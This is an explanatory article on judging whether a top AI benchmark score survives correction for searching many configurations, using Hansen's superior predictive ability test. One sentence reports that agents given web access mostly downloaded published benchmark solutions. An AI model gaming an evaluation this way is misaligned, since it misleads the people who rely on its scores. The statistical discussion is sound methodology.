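# Does a top AI benchmark score survive correction for searching many configurations? Using Hansen's superior predictive ability test

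## Why the best of many benchmark scores tends to be too high

Hansen's superior predictive ability (SPA) test is a statistical method for judging the best of many candidates evaluated on the same data. The economist Peter Reinhard Hansen published it in 2005 for economic forecasts. AI developers face the same problem with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks (its items) used to score systems. A developer usually tries several checkpoints (saved stages of a model's training), prompt wordings, sampling settings or versions of the surrounding software, and then reports the highest score. Each complete way of running the system is a configuration, and every configuration that the developer scored and could have reported as the best is a candidate.

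The highest score reflects some luck along with ability. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, separate two questions: which candidate looked best on the items used in the search, and how well the candidate that such a search returns would do, on average, on fresh items. Without a search, the two have the same answer. After a search, the winning score tends to be higher than the performance on fresh items. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

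### What a score estimates

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the items of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. A system's true score is its average over that population, and its observed score is its average over the items in the benchmark. The population is hypothetical, since benchmark authors seldom draw their items at random from anything. But without assuming it, we can use a score only to describe performance on a few hundred questions, not to make a wider claim about ability.

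A different draw of items would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. When each item is either right or wrong, it equals the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of items. A system that answers 80% of 400 items correctly has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, here from 76.1% to 83.9%, and intervals built this way contain the true score in about 95 of 100 repetitions. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. The formula also covers the variation that arises when models sample their answers at random, as many do, and so may get the same item right on one run and wrong on the next.

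Developers usually claim that a candidate beats some comparison system, which should be chosen without looking at the results. If both ran on the same items, the natural measure is the paired difference, the candidate's score on each item minus the comparison system's. Suppose the comparison system gets 320 of 400 items right and the candidate gets 332. They disagree on 48 items, of which the candidate alone gets 30 right and the comparison system alone gets 18. The average paired difference is 12/400, or 3 points. Its standard error is 1.7 points, because the 352 items on which they agree all contribute a difference of zero. Ignoring the pairing and combining the two separate standard errors would give 2.7 points. Miller calls this gain in precision "free", since questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others, even unrelated ones.

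A significance test helps judge whether a lead of 3 points is more than luck. The claim that the test may reject is called the null hypothesis. For one candidate chosen in advance, the null hypothesis is that the candidate is truly no better than the comparison system. The p value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. A lead of 3 points is 1.74 standard errors, and a normal curve has 4.1% of its area beyond that point, so the p value is 0.041. This is below the customary threshold of 0.05, so the developer may reject the null hypothesis. After a search, the null hypothesis has to be that none of the candidates the developer tried is truly better than the comparison system.

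The bootstrap is another way to estimate the standard error. The analyst draws 400 items at random from the 400, putting each one back before the next draw, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then recalculates the average difference on this new set and repeats the process a few thousand times. The spread of the results estimates how much the average would vary from one draw of items to another. Miller considers this unnecessary for a plain average, because the formula is enough, and would keep the bootstrap for complicated sampling schemes or estimators. The highest of 20 averages is a complicated estimator. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) argues that anyone who knew the population of tasks could repeatedly draw new leaderboards from it to see how the top score varies, and that the observed tasks are a good stand-in for that population.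 Each draw takes a task together with every system's score on it, which preserves any tendency of the systems to fail on the same tasks.

### The arithmetic of the winner's curse

Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good configurations, each with a true score of 80% and a standard error of 2 points, and reports the highest observed score. Assume for now that the errors are independent and that each score is as likely to fall above 80% as below it. The chance that none of the 20 scores is above 80% is then one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so the reported score is practically certain to be too high.

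By how much is a matter of one integral. Let φ(x) be the height of the standard normal curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) at x, and Φ(x) the share of its area below x. For one particular draw to be the highest, and to lie at x, the other n − 1 draws must all lie below x, which happens with probability Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n draws may be the highest, so the average value of the highest is

n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

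a special case of the formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). For 10 draws it gives 1.54, as in a table from the University of Washington, and for 20 draws 1.87. With a standard error of 2 points, the best of 20 equal configurations therefore scores 2 × 1.87, or about 3.7 points, too high on average. The developer reports 83.7% for a system whose true score is 80%.

The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates. It is 5.0 points for 100 candidates, only 1.3 more than for 20. A common shortcut replaces the integral with √(2 ln n), but Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, caution that it holds only for large n. For 4 candidates it gives 1.67 instead of the correct 1.03, and for 20 it is still almost a third too high.

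Independent errors inflate the top score more than positively correlated ones, but configurations of one model seldom have independent errors. Two wordings of a prompt usually fail on many of the same items, so both scores drop if the benchmark contains unusually many of those items. Hu and Tang therefore split each candidate's error into a part that all candidates share and a part of its own. The shared part moves every score equally, so it doesn't affect which candidate wins, and it averages to zero over fresh sets of items. Only the candidates' own parts contribute to the winner's curse. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the own part is √(1 − ρ) times that of the whole error. At a correlation of 0.5 the 3.7 points become 2.6, and at 0.9 they become 1.2.

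The size of the shared part depends on the search. Hu and Tang had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions, four rewrites at a time, and measured each rewrite's gain over the instruction then in use. The variance specific to each rewrite was 44 to 60% of the total. That makes the winner's curse a quarter to a third smaller than it would be if the errors were independent, so most of it remains.

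Real candidates also differ in ability, which lowers the overstatement further because the winner then ranks first partly on merit. Suppose the true scores of the 20 candidates have a standard deviation of 2 points, the same as the independent error in each measurement. On average, the winner's observed score will be 5.3 points above the candidates' mean, with half of that lead due to ability and half to luck. A search can therefore find a better configuration and still exaggerate how good it is, and the winning score alone is not enough to determine how much of the lead is real.

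Hu and Tang checked this arithmetic against data. In nine settings, they used 8 to 256 items to pick the best rewrite in each group, then rescored it on other items. The share of the winner's lead over its group that survived rescoring differed from the share calculated from the model by 0.034 on average, or by 0.064 when they assumed normal curves throughout. The model's inputs came from the same runs, so this checks consistency more than prediction. When they used 16 items to pick the winner, between 1% and 51% of its lead survived.

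### Why an error bar on the winner does not help

The usual error bar doesn't correct this bias, because it is centred on a winning score that tends to be too high. A standard error describes how far the score of a configuration chosen in advance would typically fall above or below its true value. Xu and colleagues point out that each system's score on a leaderboard is right on average, but sorting the scores introduces an error that no single system's standard error can capture.

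In the example of 20 equal configurations, the winner's 95% interval contains the true score only if the highest of the 20 errors is below 1.96 standard errors. Each error has a 0.975 probability of being below that limit, and the probability that all 20 are below it is 0.975²⁰, or about 0.60. The interval therefore misses the true score about 40% of the time instead of the intended 5%, and in almost every miss the measured score is too high.

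| Equally good candidates, independent errors | Average overstatement of the best score (standard error 2 points) | Chance that the winner's ordinary 95% interval contains its true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 95% |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 88% |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 78% |
| 20 | 3.7 points | 60% |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 8% |

A larger benchmark reduces the overstatement and the standard error at the same rate, so the confidence interval misses the true score just as often. With 1,600 items instead of 400, the best of 20 scores is too high by 1.9 points and its standard error is 1 point. Xu and colleagues observe that the overstatement also persists on private benchmarks, because it comes from sampling noise. Keeping the items secret addresses a different problem, that models may have seen the answers.

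### The Bonferroni and Šidák corrections

One long-standing remedy is to require stronger evidence without changing the score. If 20 candidates are all exactly as good as the comparison system and their tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes at the 0.05 threshold is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of candidates, here giving 0.0025, or equivalently multiplies the smallest p value by 20. This keeps the chance of any false pass at or below 0.05 however the candidates are related, because the chance of at least one of several events cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. The Šidák correction sets the threshold at 1 − 0.95^(1/20), or 0.00256, which is exact for independent tests and hardly different in practice.

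If the candidate that led by 3 points was the best of 20, it no longer passes under either correction. Its p value rises from 0.041 to 0.82 under Bonferroni and 0.57 under Šidák. At the same standard error, the best of 20 would need a lead of about 4.8 points to pass, compared with 2.8 points for a single candidate chosen in advance.

That requirement is too strict when the candidates fail on the same items. Suppose 19 of the 20 prompts are trivial rewordings of the first and yield identical answers. The developer has in effect run one experiment with a 5% risk of a false alarm, so no correction is needed. Bonferroni still cuts the risk to 0.25%, and more real improvements go undetected as a result. Most searches fall somewhere between 20 copies and 20 unrelated systems, but neither correction accounts for how strongly the candidates' results are correlated.

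### Where the SPA test came from

Forecasters and traders ran into this problem early, because they test many rules on a single history and cannot draw another. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, responded with the Reality Check, a bootstrap test for the best of many forecasting models that calculates a p value directly, without bounds of the Bonferroni kind. Hansen's SPA test is a modification of it. (Both economists use "benchmark" for the rival that a forecast must beat, which is the comparison system in the terms used above.)

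White compares the danger to a newsletter scam. A swindler tells half of a large mailing list that the market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall, then repeats this with only the people who received the correct prediction. After some months, a sizeable group has seen only correct forecasts and may pay for more.

In an early application, *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap* (Sullivan, Timmermann and White, 1998) tested 7,846 trading rules on American share prices. On stock index futures from 1984 to 1996, the best rule earned almost 10% a year and had a p value of 0.04 when considered by itself. The p value rose to 0.90 when the bootstrap accounted for all the rules tested. The bootstrap is not always so severe. For share prices from 1962 to 1986, it gave the best rule a p value of about 0.05, while a Bonferroni correction for 8,000 rules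 could show only that the p value was less than 1. This was partly because Sullivan and colleagues drew 500 bootstrap samples, which cannot resolve a p value below 0.002, and multiplying 0.002 by 8,000 gives 16. But the bootstrap could also account for the overlap between rules, many of which were close variants of one another, such as moving averages over slightly different numbers of days.

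## Stating the claim and listing what was tried

The SPA test gives a p value for one set of candidates and one comparison system. Changing either changes the p value, so the developer has to choose both and word the claim before calculating anything.

### Which claim the test supports

A developer who announces "our system is the best on this benchmark" could mean any of these:

- At least one candidate is truly better than the comparison system.
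- The reported candidate is truly better than the comparison system.
- The reported candidate is truly better than every other candidate.

The SPA test directly addresses only the claim that at least one candidate beats the comparison system. Rejecting its null hypothesis means that such a candidate exists, but doesn't identify it. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, use the same null hypothesis for a company that privately scores several variants of a model and submits the highest-scoring one to a leaderboard. They point out that the variant that truly beats the comparison system "need not be the submitted one".

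Suppose one of 20 candidates is truly 1 point better than the comparison system and the other 19 are equal to it. Each measured lead has a standard error of 2 points, and the errors are independent. The better candidate then gets the highest score only about 12% of the time. A test that correctly allows for 20 candidates rejects the null hypothesis in about 6% of repetitions. These rejections are all correct, because one candidate is better, but in about four out of five of them the top score belongs to one of the other 19.

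Yang and Chen prove a partial guarantee for the reported candidate. In their model, where errors are normally distributed, a threshold that accounts for the whole set also limits the chance that a search approves a winner that is not truly better to 5%. In the example that chance is 4.7%. But this is a share of all searches, including the many that end without a rejection, so it doesn't mean that 95% of approved winners are better. The difference between a share of all searches and a share of approved winners matters most when real improvements are small. If the one good candidate led by 8 points instead of 1, the test would reject 89% of the time, and the winner would almost always be that candidate.

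The claim to be best of all requires comparisons among the candidates themselves, which takes other methods.

A testable version of the announcement might read, "At least one of the 20 configurations in our log has a higher true average score, on tasks like those in version 2 of this benchmark, than our March release with its default prompt." *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asks evaluators to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run anything. This guidance, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), also describes preregistration as best practice, which means evaluators write up and approve the planned experiments, and even a draft report, before they start work with the model.

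### Choosing the comparison system

The right comparison system depends on what the developer wants to show. Beating the previous leader is evidence of progress in the field, while beating the same model with its default prompt shows only that the tuning helped. A simple baseline is useful for judging a more elaborate method, because several elaborate methods can compete closely with each other and all be worse than the baseline. *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from models that can fill in several words at once. The ranking of methods for doing this changed with the prompt template, so each could look like an advance under some template, but all of them consistently did worse than filling in one token (a word or part of one) at a time.

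The developer should choose the comparison system before scoring any candidate. A common mistake is to use the runner-up from the same results. The winner is then certain to lead, and the error rate of an ordinary test of that lead depends on how many close rivals there were. If two equally good candidates are far better than the rest, a test at the 0.05 threshold wrongly declares the winner better 10% of the time, because a lucky score for either one can pass the test. With 20 equally good candidates and independent errors, the rate is only about 0.2%, because the runner-up was lucky too. The second-highest of 20 scores is on average 1.41 standard errors too high, compared with 1.87 for the highest. The developer can't tell which situation applies, so the p value has no clear meaning.

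Adjacent models on a leaderboard are also usually too close to tell apart. Yang and Chen examined 394 adjacent pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to pass an ordinary significance test, even without correction for a search. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors.

Choosing a weak rival after seeing the results inflates the lead. If five published systems are equally good, each with a standard error of 2 points, the lowest score is on average 2.3 points below that system's true score. A developer who picks that system as the rival adds an average of 2.3 points to the lead without improving anything. The previous leader's score is probably too high, because it was also the best result of a search, often on the same items. That makes it harder to beat, so comparing against it is more cautious.

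The comparison system needs a complete configuration too, including its prompt and surrounding software. The International Network advises always using the same scoring criteria and graders for all systems being compared. Prompts may differ if the aim is to get the best performance out of each model. But if a developer tries 20 prompts on a new model and runs the old one with its default prompt, a rejection shows only that a tuned system beats an untuned one, not that the new model is better. The claim should be worded accordingly.

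### What counts as a candidate

The list of candidates has to include every configuration the developer ran on the benchmark's items. A configuration is a combination of prompt, checkpoint, random seed, decoding settings (such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is), version of the surrounding software and rule for extracting answers. Four prompts and three software versions allow 12 combinations, but if the developer ran only five of them, the list has five candidates.

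Configurations that were never run on the items used for the final score don't count as candidates. The International Network recommends dividing a benchmark into a handful of items for exploration, 70 to 80% for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score, and it lists tuning on the items used for the final score among "the most common and consequential mistakes". A developer who follows this advice and scores one configuration on the final items has one candidate, however many were tried during tuning. But the final score is less precise because it uses fewer items. In the earlier example of a system that gets 80% of 400 items right, keeping only a quarter of the items for the final score doubles the standard error from 2 points to 4. The SPA test is for developers who could not accept that loss of precision or did not plan to set items aside.

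How much a search can change a score depends on the models and the benchmark. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt, trying 30 punctuation marks and symbols. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the gap between the best and worst character was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. They could rank any of these three models first by choosing the character. GPT-4o's score ranged from 33% to 79%.

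Those models date from 2024, and more recent ones vary less. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing their meaning. Paraphrasing changed the average score of Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.4 points, and padding the prompt with spaces, quotation marks or line breaks changed it by 3.3. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the figures were 5.7 and 1.6. Typos and similar errors lowered the two models' scores more, by 6.5 and 9.3 points respectively, but a developer seeking a higher score would have no reason to add them. Most of the other changes also lowered scores, so these ranges overstate what a developer could gain from a search. They better indicate how much a comparison system could lose from bad formatting.

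Some of the variation in scores between settings is noise. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four widely used programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Each program has its own prompt, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI ran OpenAI's gpt-oss model with various prompts and temperatures, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much, so a developer who reported the 80% would mostly be reporting a lucky result.

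Agents, which work through a task in many steps, add another choice, the harness or scaffold. This is the software that gives the model tools and controls what information it receives at each step. Published scores sometimes differ widely between harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro with a standardised harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own, Claude Code. On SWE-bench Verified, also a programming benchmark, Epoch AI reports differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

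Later experiments suggest that such figures are not typical. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, object that almost all the earlier comparisons ran each combination only once, and that some harnesses were poorly connected to the benchmark. One harness's score rose from 19.1% to 73.4% when a full adapter replaced a minimal one. They ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated runs with nothing changed. They tested four of the models on the larger set of 445 programming tasks, and in eight of twelve comparisons they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points between harnesses. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) also tested three models in three harnesses, on 642 tasks. The gap between a model's best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3,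 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling.

The exceptions in Liu and Han's results depended on the model. The harness OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B but led one of them by 14 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. So a developer can't assume that the choice of harness didn't affect the score, or subtract a standard allowance for it. The effect of the harness on model rankings is also hard to predict. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how far different harnesses agree on which models are better, with 1 as perfect agreement, and found 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, though both estimates are imprecise.

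Ten runs of the same system count as ten candidates if the developer could have reported any one of them, but as one candidate if the developer committed in advance to reporting their average, which is also more precise than a single run's score. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which ten runs of an unchanged system on SWE-bench Verified differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the system, with standard deviations above 1.5 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten runs would be about 2.3 points above their average.

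The rule for extracting answers is easy to forget, because a developer can change it without running the model again. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested five families of formatting instructions on four models and seven tasks, and found that accuracy varied largely because the scoring software could read some answers and not others. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) reports that the correlation between model rankings under different prompts rose from 0.31 with fixed matching rules to 0.92 with a language model as judge. Each extraction rule a developer tries produces another candidate. The comparison system's answers need rescoring under the same rule, or the candidate may win only because its answers were scored more leniently.

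### Why failed attempts belong on the list

Suppose the best candidate leads by 4.25 points with a standard error of 1.7, a lead of 2.5 standard errors. The p value for a single candidate chosen in advance would be 0.006. If the developer tried 20 configurations with independent errors, the Šidák correction raises it to 0.12, which is not convincing evidence. If the developer lists only the five that looked promising, the corrected p value is 0.03 and the claim passes. Although the bootstrap in the SPA test can account for overlap between candidates, it can't correct for candidates missing from the data.

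Failed attempts are relevant even if nobody would have reported them, because they became failures only when the scores came in, and with better luck any of them might have won. Hansen's test already limits the influence of clearly poor candidates, so developers don't need to remove them by hand.

Excluding a run does no harm if the reason would apply equally to a high or a low score. In Liu and Han's early experiments with web access, 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published solution from GitHub, so they discarded those runs and cut off the network. Debugging is riskier, because a developer who looks for faults only after a disappointing score gives unlucky configurations a second chance that lucky ones don't get. Applying the same checks to every run avoids this problem.

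### The table and the search log

The test needs item-level results, because average scores don't show which candidates fail on the same items. The data go into a table with one row per item and one column per candidate, plus a column for the comparison system. Here are four rows of an invented example:

| Item | Comparison system | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C (average of three runs) |
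|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |

Subtracting the comparison system's column from each candidate's column gives the paired differences, which are 0, 1, 0 and 0 for candidate A and −0.67, 1, 0 and 0.67 for candidate C. If the developer tried several extraction rules, the comparison system has a column for each rule, and each candidate's scores are paired with the column that uses the same rule.

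The developer also needs a rule for missing scores, preferably set before any turn up. Liu and Han score trials that run out of time or steps like any others, usually as failures, but exclude trials lost to infrastructure faults. They then compare two harnesses only on tasks scored in both. In a larger table, every column should likewise cover the same rows. If the developer abandoned a candidate after 50 of 400 items, dropping it would hide part of the search, so the cleanest solution is to finish the run.

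Each row should also have labels for the part of the benchmark it comes from and for any group it belongs to, such as questions about the same passage. These labels matter when the headline score is an average of several benchmarks. Yang and Chen studied five fine-tuned versions of a Qwen model, scored by their average result on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Because GSM8K had only 9% of the items but equal weight in the average, it accounted for about 91% of the average's sampling variance.

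The search log is a separate record with one entry per run. Each entry should specify the model version and provider, prompt, sampling settings, reasoning effort, harness version, network access and extraction rule precisely enough for someone else to repeat the run. The harness version is needed because popular harnesses release more than two versions a day, according to a study that Liu and Han cite. The provider matters too, since Epoch AI found that some returned empty or truncated answers for the same open model, and that one ignored the requested level of reasoning.

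The International Network asks evaluators to record which settings they tried and discarded, what they changed at each step and why, and how each change affected the results. It also asks them to label every run as debugging, development or final. For the SPA test, it also helps to record the items each run was scored on and the earlier run, if any, that prompted it. Recording the earlier run shows whether the search was adaptive, which affects how far the test's result can be trusted.

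### A checklist for judging someone else's claim

- Find the exact claim. If a developer says that the reported system is better, or that it is the best of all, a rejection by the SPA test is not enough by itself.
- Check when and why the developer chose the comparison system. Be suspicious of a runner-up from the same results, or of an old system with an unusually low score.
- Compare the treatment of the two sides. Look for differences in prompts, harnesses, reasoning effort and the amount of tuning, and make sure that the same rule scored both.
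- Count the candidates. The number should include seeds, reruns, checkpoints and extraction rules as well as prompts, and it should match the search log. If there is no log, the most anyone can do is ask how large a search the lead would survive.
- Ask which items the developer used for tuning. If they were separate from the items behind the reported score, the attempts made during tuning don't need correction.
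- Read the reasons for excluded runs, and check that they would have applied to high scores too.
- Look for repeated runs of the same configuration. A lead no larger than the difference between two such runs is weak evidence, especially on a small benchmark.
- Ask for the item-by-candidate table. With it, anyone can repeat the test, including with a different comparison system.

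## How Hansen's test works

The SPA test turns the table of paired differences into one p value for the whole search. Suppose a developer scored m candidates on n items. Let d̄ₖ be the mean paired difference of candidate k on those items, and let the true difference μₖ be its value over the whole population of items. Hansen's null hypothesis is

μₖ ≤ 0 for every candidate k = 1, …, m.

Economists usually score forecasts by their errors. They subtract the candidate's error from the comparison system's, so a positive difference still favours the candidate.

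This null hypothesis covers very different situations. All 100 candidates in a search may be exactly as good as the comparison system, or one may be as good while the other 99 are far worse. Luck tends to produce a higher top score in the first case. Kim (2020), in *On the Size Control of the Hybrid Test for Predictive Ability*, points out that the distribution of the top result depends on which candidates are truly equal to the comparison system, which nobody knows. A printed table therefore cannot supply the critical value, which the test statistic must exceed for the test to reject the null hypothesis. White and Hansen both calculate it from the data, but they make different assumptions about the candidates.

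### White's Reality Check

The Reality Check uses the largest unscaled difference, √n × max d̄ₖ, as its statistic. To find how large the statistic could be by luck, White assumes that every candidate exactly equals the comparison system. Kim calls this the least favourable case, because lowering any true difference below zero can only lower the maximum. A critical value high enough for this case is also high enough for the others, so in large samples the test rejects a true null hypothesis no more than 5% of the time.

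The bootstrap estimates how large the test statistic could get by luck under that assumption. In each bootstrap sample, the analyst recalculates every candidate's mean difference and subtracts the candidate's original d̄ₖ. This removes the candidate's original lead or deficit, so every candidate is centred on zero. The analyst then records the largest result, multiplied by √n. The p value is the share of recorded values that are at least as large as the real statistic.

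White's assumption reduces the test's power when the search includes bad candidates. Power is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when some candidate truly is better. Suppose one candidate has a true lead of 3 standard errors. If it is the only candidate, a test at the 0.05 threshold has a power of 91%. Suppose the search also includes 99 candidates that are too bad to get the top score, with independent errors of the same size. White's calculation treats them as if they were as good as the comparison system, so the critical value rises from 1.6 to 3.3 standard errors and the power drops to 39%. If the bad candidates' standard errors are twice as large as the good candidate's, the critical value becomes 6.6 of the good candidate's standard errors, and the power is about 0.02%.

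A developer who keeps a complete log, including failures, would suffer most from this. Someone could also deliberately protect the comparison system by adding useless candidates to the list. Hansen's 2005 paper, *A Test for Superior Predictive Ability*, makes two changes to reduce these problems.

### Dividing each difference by its standard error

Hansen studentizes the differences. Let sₖ be the estimated standard error of d̄ₖ, and let tₖ = d̄ₖ / sₖ. With independent items, sₖ is the standard deviation of the candidate's paired differences divided by √n. The SPA statistic is

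T = max(0, t₁, t₂, …, tₘ),

the largest studentized difference, or zero if none is positive.

Hansen gives an example with two candidates in which studentizing raises the test's power from about 15% to 53%. A simple calculation gives similar figures. Suppose candidate A has a true lead of 2 points and a standard error of 1 point, candidate B has no true lead and a standard error of 2 points, and their errors are independent and normally distributed. Without studentizing, the critical value for the larger observed lead is 3.3 points, because B alone exceeds that by chance almost 5% of the time. A exceeds it only 10% of the time, and the test's power is 14%. With studentizing, each candidate's critical value is 1.95 times its own standard error. A exceeds that 52% of the time, and the power rises to 53%.

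Standard errors also differ between candidates in a configuration search, because they depend on how many items a candidate and the comparison system disagree on. A reworded prompt may change the outcome on 20 of 400 items, and a new checkpoint on 160. If both lead the comparison system by 3 points, the lead is 2.7 standard errors for the prompt but only 0.9 for the checkpoint. The candidate with the largest tₖ therefore does not always have the highest score, so a developer should check which candidate produced T before reporting the p value with the top score.

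### Letting poor candidates stay poor

Hansen also changes the assumption about the candidates. The bootstrap needs a true difference for each candidate that agrees with the null hypothesis, which we can call its null mean, cₖ. White sets every cₖ to zero. Hansen's rule, with natural logarithms, is

cₖ = d̄ₖ if tₖ ≤ −√(2 log log n), and cₖ = 0 otherwise.

In the bootstrap, a candidate that did clearly worse than the comparison system keeps its poor mean, so it seldom produces the maximum and hardly affects the critical value. The test treats every other candidate as equal to the comparison system, even if it scored higher. In the example of one good candidate and 99 hopeless ones, the critical value returns to about 1.6 standard errors and the power to about 91%.

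The bound is −1.83 for 200 items, −1.89 for 400 and −2.11 for 10,000. It comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far an average moves from its true value as data accumulate. With enough items, a candidate that equals the comparison system stays above the bound, while a truly worse one falls below it because its tₖ becomes more negative roughly in proportion to √n.

A bound fixed at −1.89 would not have this property, since about 3% of equal candidates would fall below it however many items there were. Song (2012), in *Testing Predictive Ability and Power Robustification*, notes that a fixed threshold makes this kind of test invalid in large samples. The exact formula matters less than the rate at which the bound moves. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, credit Hansen with the idea and say later work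 proposed other rates. Their own version of the bound also has to move more slowly than √n.

On a benchmark of ordinary size, the rule misclassifies some candidates. With 400 items, about 3% of candidates that equal the comparison system fall below the bound by chance. The rule treats them as poor, which makes the critical value slightly too low. A candidate that is truly worse by one standard error falls below the bound only 19% of the time. The rule usually treats such a candidate as an equal, which reduces the test's power somewhat.

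### The bootstrap, step by step

1. Calculate d̄ₖ, sₖ and tₖ for every candidate, and then T.
2. Use the bound to choose the null mean cₖ of every candidate.
3. Draw n whole rows of the table with replacement, so that every candidate appears with its result on the same items.
4. Calculate each candidate's mean difference on the drawn rows, d̄ₖ\*, and then zₖ = (d̄ₖ\* − d̄ₖ + cₖ) / sₖ.
5. Record T\* = max(0, z₁, z₂, …, zₘ).
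6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 B times. The p value is the share of the T\* values that are at least as large as T.

For a candidate that counts as an equal, cₖ is zero and step 4 centres the candidate's results on zero. For a poor candidate, cₖ equals d̄ₖ, so the two cancel and the results stay centred on the candidate's poor average. Step 4 uses the standard errors from step 1. Corradi and colleagues contrast this with their own method, which estimates a new standard error from every bootstrap sample.

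If no candidate outscores the comparison system, T is zero and the p value should be 1. But when all candidates are far worse, every T\* is also zero, so a program that counts only T\* values strictly above T returns a p value of 0. Counting ties, as in step 6, prevents this error.

The number of repetitions limits the precision of the p value. *Testing for Superior Predictive Ability using Ox* (Hansen, Kim and Lunde, 2003), a manual for an early program, gives a default of 1,000. At that setting, a p value near 0.05 has a standard error of 0.007 from the random draws alone, so a second run can easily move it across the 0.05 threshold. With 10,000 repetitions, the standard error is 0.002.

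In forecasting, a large error in one month is often followed by a large error in the next. Hansen therefore uses the stationary bootstrap, which resamples runs of consecutive periods instead of single periods. The length of each run is random, with an average of two periods in the manual's default setting. Benchmark items can be resampled one at a time if they are independent, but items that come in groups must be resampled by group.

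The Python library arch includes the test. The examples on arch's page *Multiple Comparisons* use losses, where lower is better. A developer who has scores must first convert them to losses, for instance by subtracting each one from 1. Otherwise the test checks whether any candidate is worse than the comparison system. The page describes a p value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true given the data, which is a common mistake.

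Adding a candidate later requires little new computation. White and Song both describe procedures that store the largest result so far, in the real data and in each bootstrap sample, and update it for each new model. The analyst must score the new candidate on the same bootstrap samples, so the program should save the list of drawn items or the random seed. The p value then accounts for the earlier candidates, but it doesn't correct for using their scores to choose the new one.

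### The lower, consistent and upper p values

Programs for the SPA test usually report three p values. All three use the same T and the same resampling, but different null means in step 2. The consistent p value uses Hansen's bound. The upper p value uses a null mean of zero for every candidate, as White's Reality Check does, but differs from the Reality Check because it keeps the studentized statistic. The lower p value uses each negative average as that candidate's null mean, however small the deficit.

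The example has 400 items and three candidates, each with a standard error of 1.7 points. The last row assumes independent, normally distributed errors.

| Candidate | Mean difference | Studentized difference | Null mean, lower | Null mean, consistent | Null mean, upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | 1.76 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | −0.59 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −6 | −3.53 | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| **p value** | | | **0.048** | **0.076** | **0.112** |

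Candidate C is 6 points behind and has no realistic chance of being the best, so the consistent p value discounts it. Candidate B is less than one standard error behind and might well be as good as the comparison system, so the lower p value, which discounts B too, overstates the evidence for candidate A.

Hansen and colleagues describe the lower and upper values as bounds on the true p value in large samples, and the arch documentation recommends the consistent p value for general use. A developer should choose it before seeing the results, because picking the most favourable of the three adds another search.

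If the consistent value is well below the upper one, the list contains clearly poor candidates, which would have made a more conservative test much harder to pass. If the lower value is well below the consistent one, this suggests that some candidates are slightly behind, but not by enough for the data to distinguish them from equals. If all three values are on the same side of 0.05, the decision doesn't depend on how the test treats poor candidates. In the example, a claim based on the lower value would depend entirely on treating B as inferior, with little evidence that it is.

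A high p value doesn't show that the comparison system is the best, because the test may have had little power. Hansen and colleagues recommend looking at the critical value in such cases, since it shows how large a lead the test required. If the critical value is 3 and the best candidate's standard error is 1.7 points, its lead would have had to exceed 5.1 points to be significant. A failure to reject is then only weak evidence against an improvement of 2 or 3 points.

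### What the simulations found

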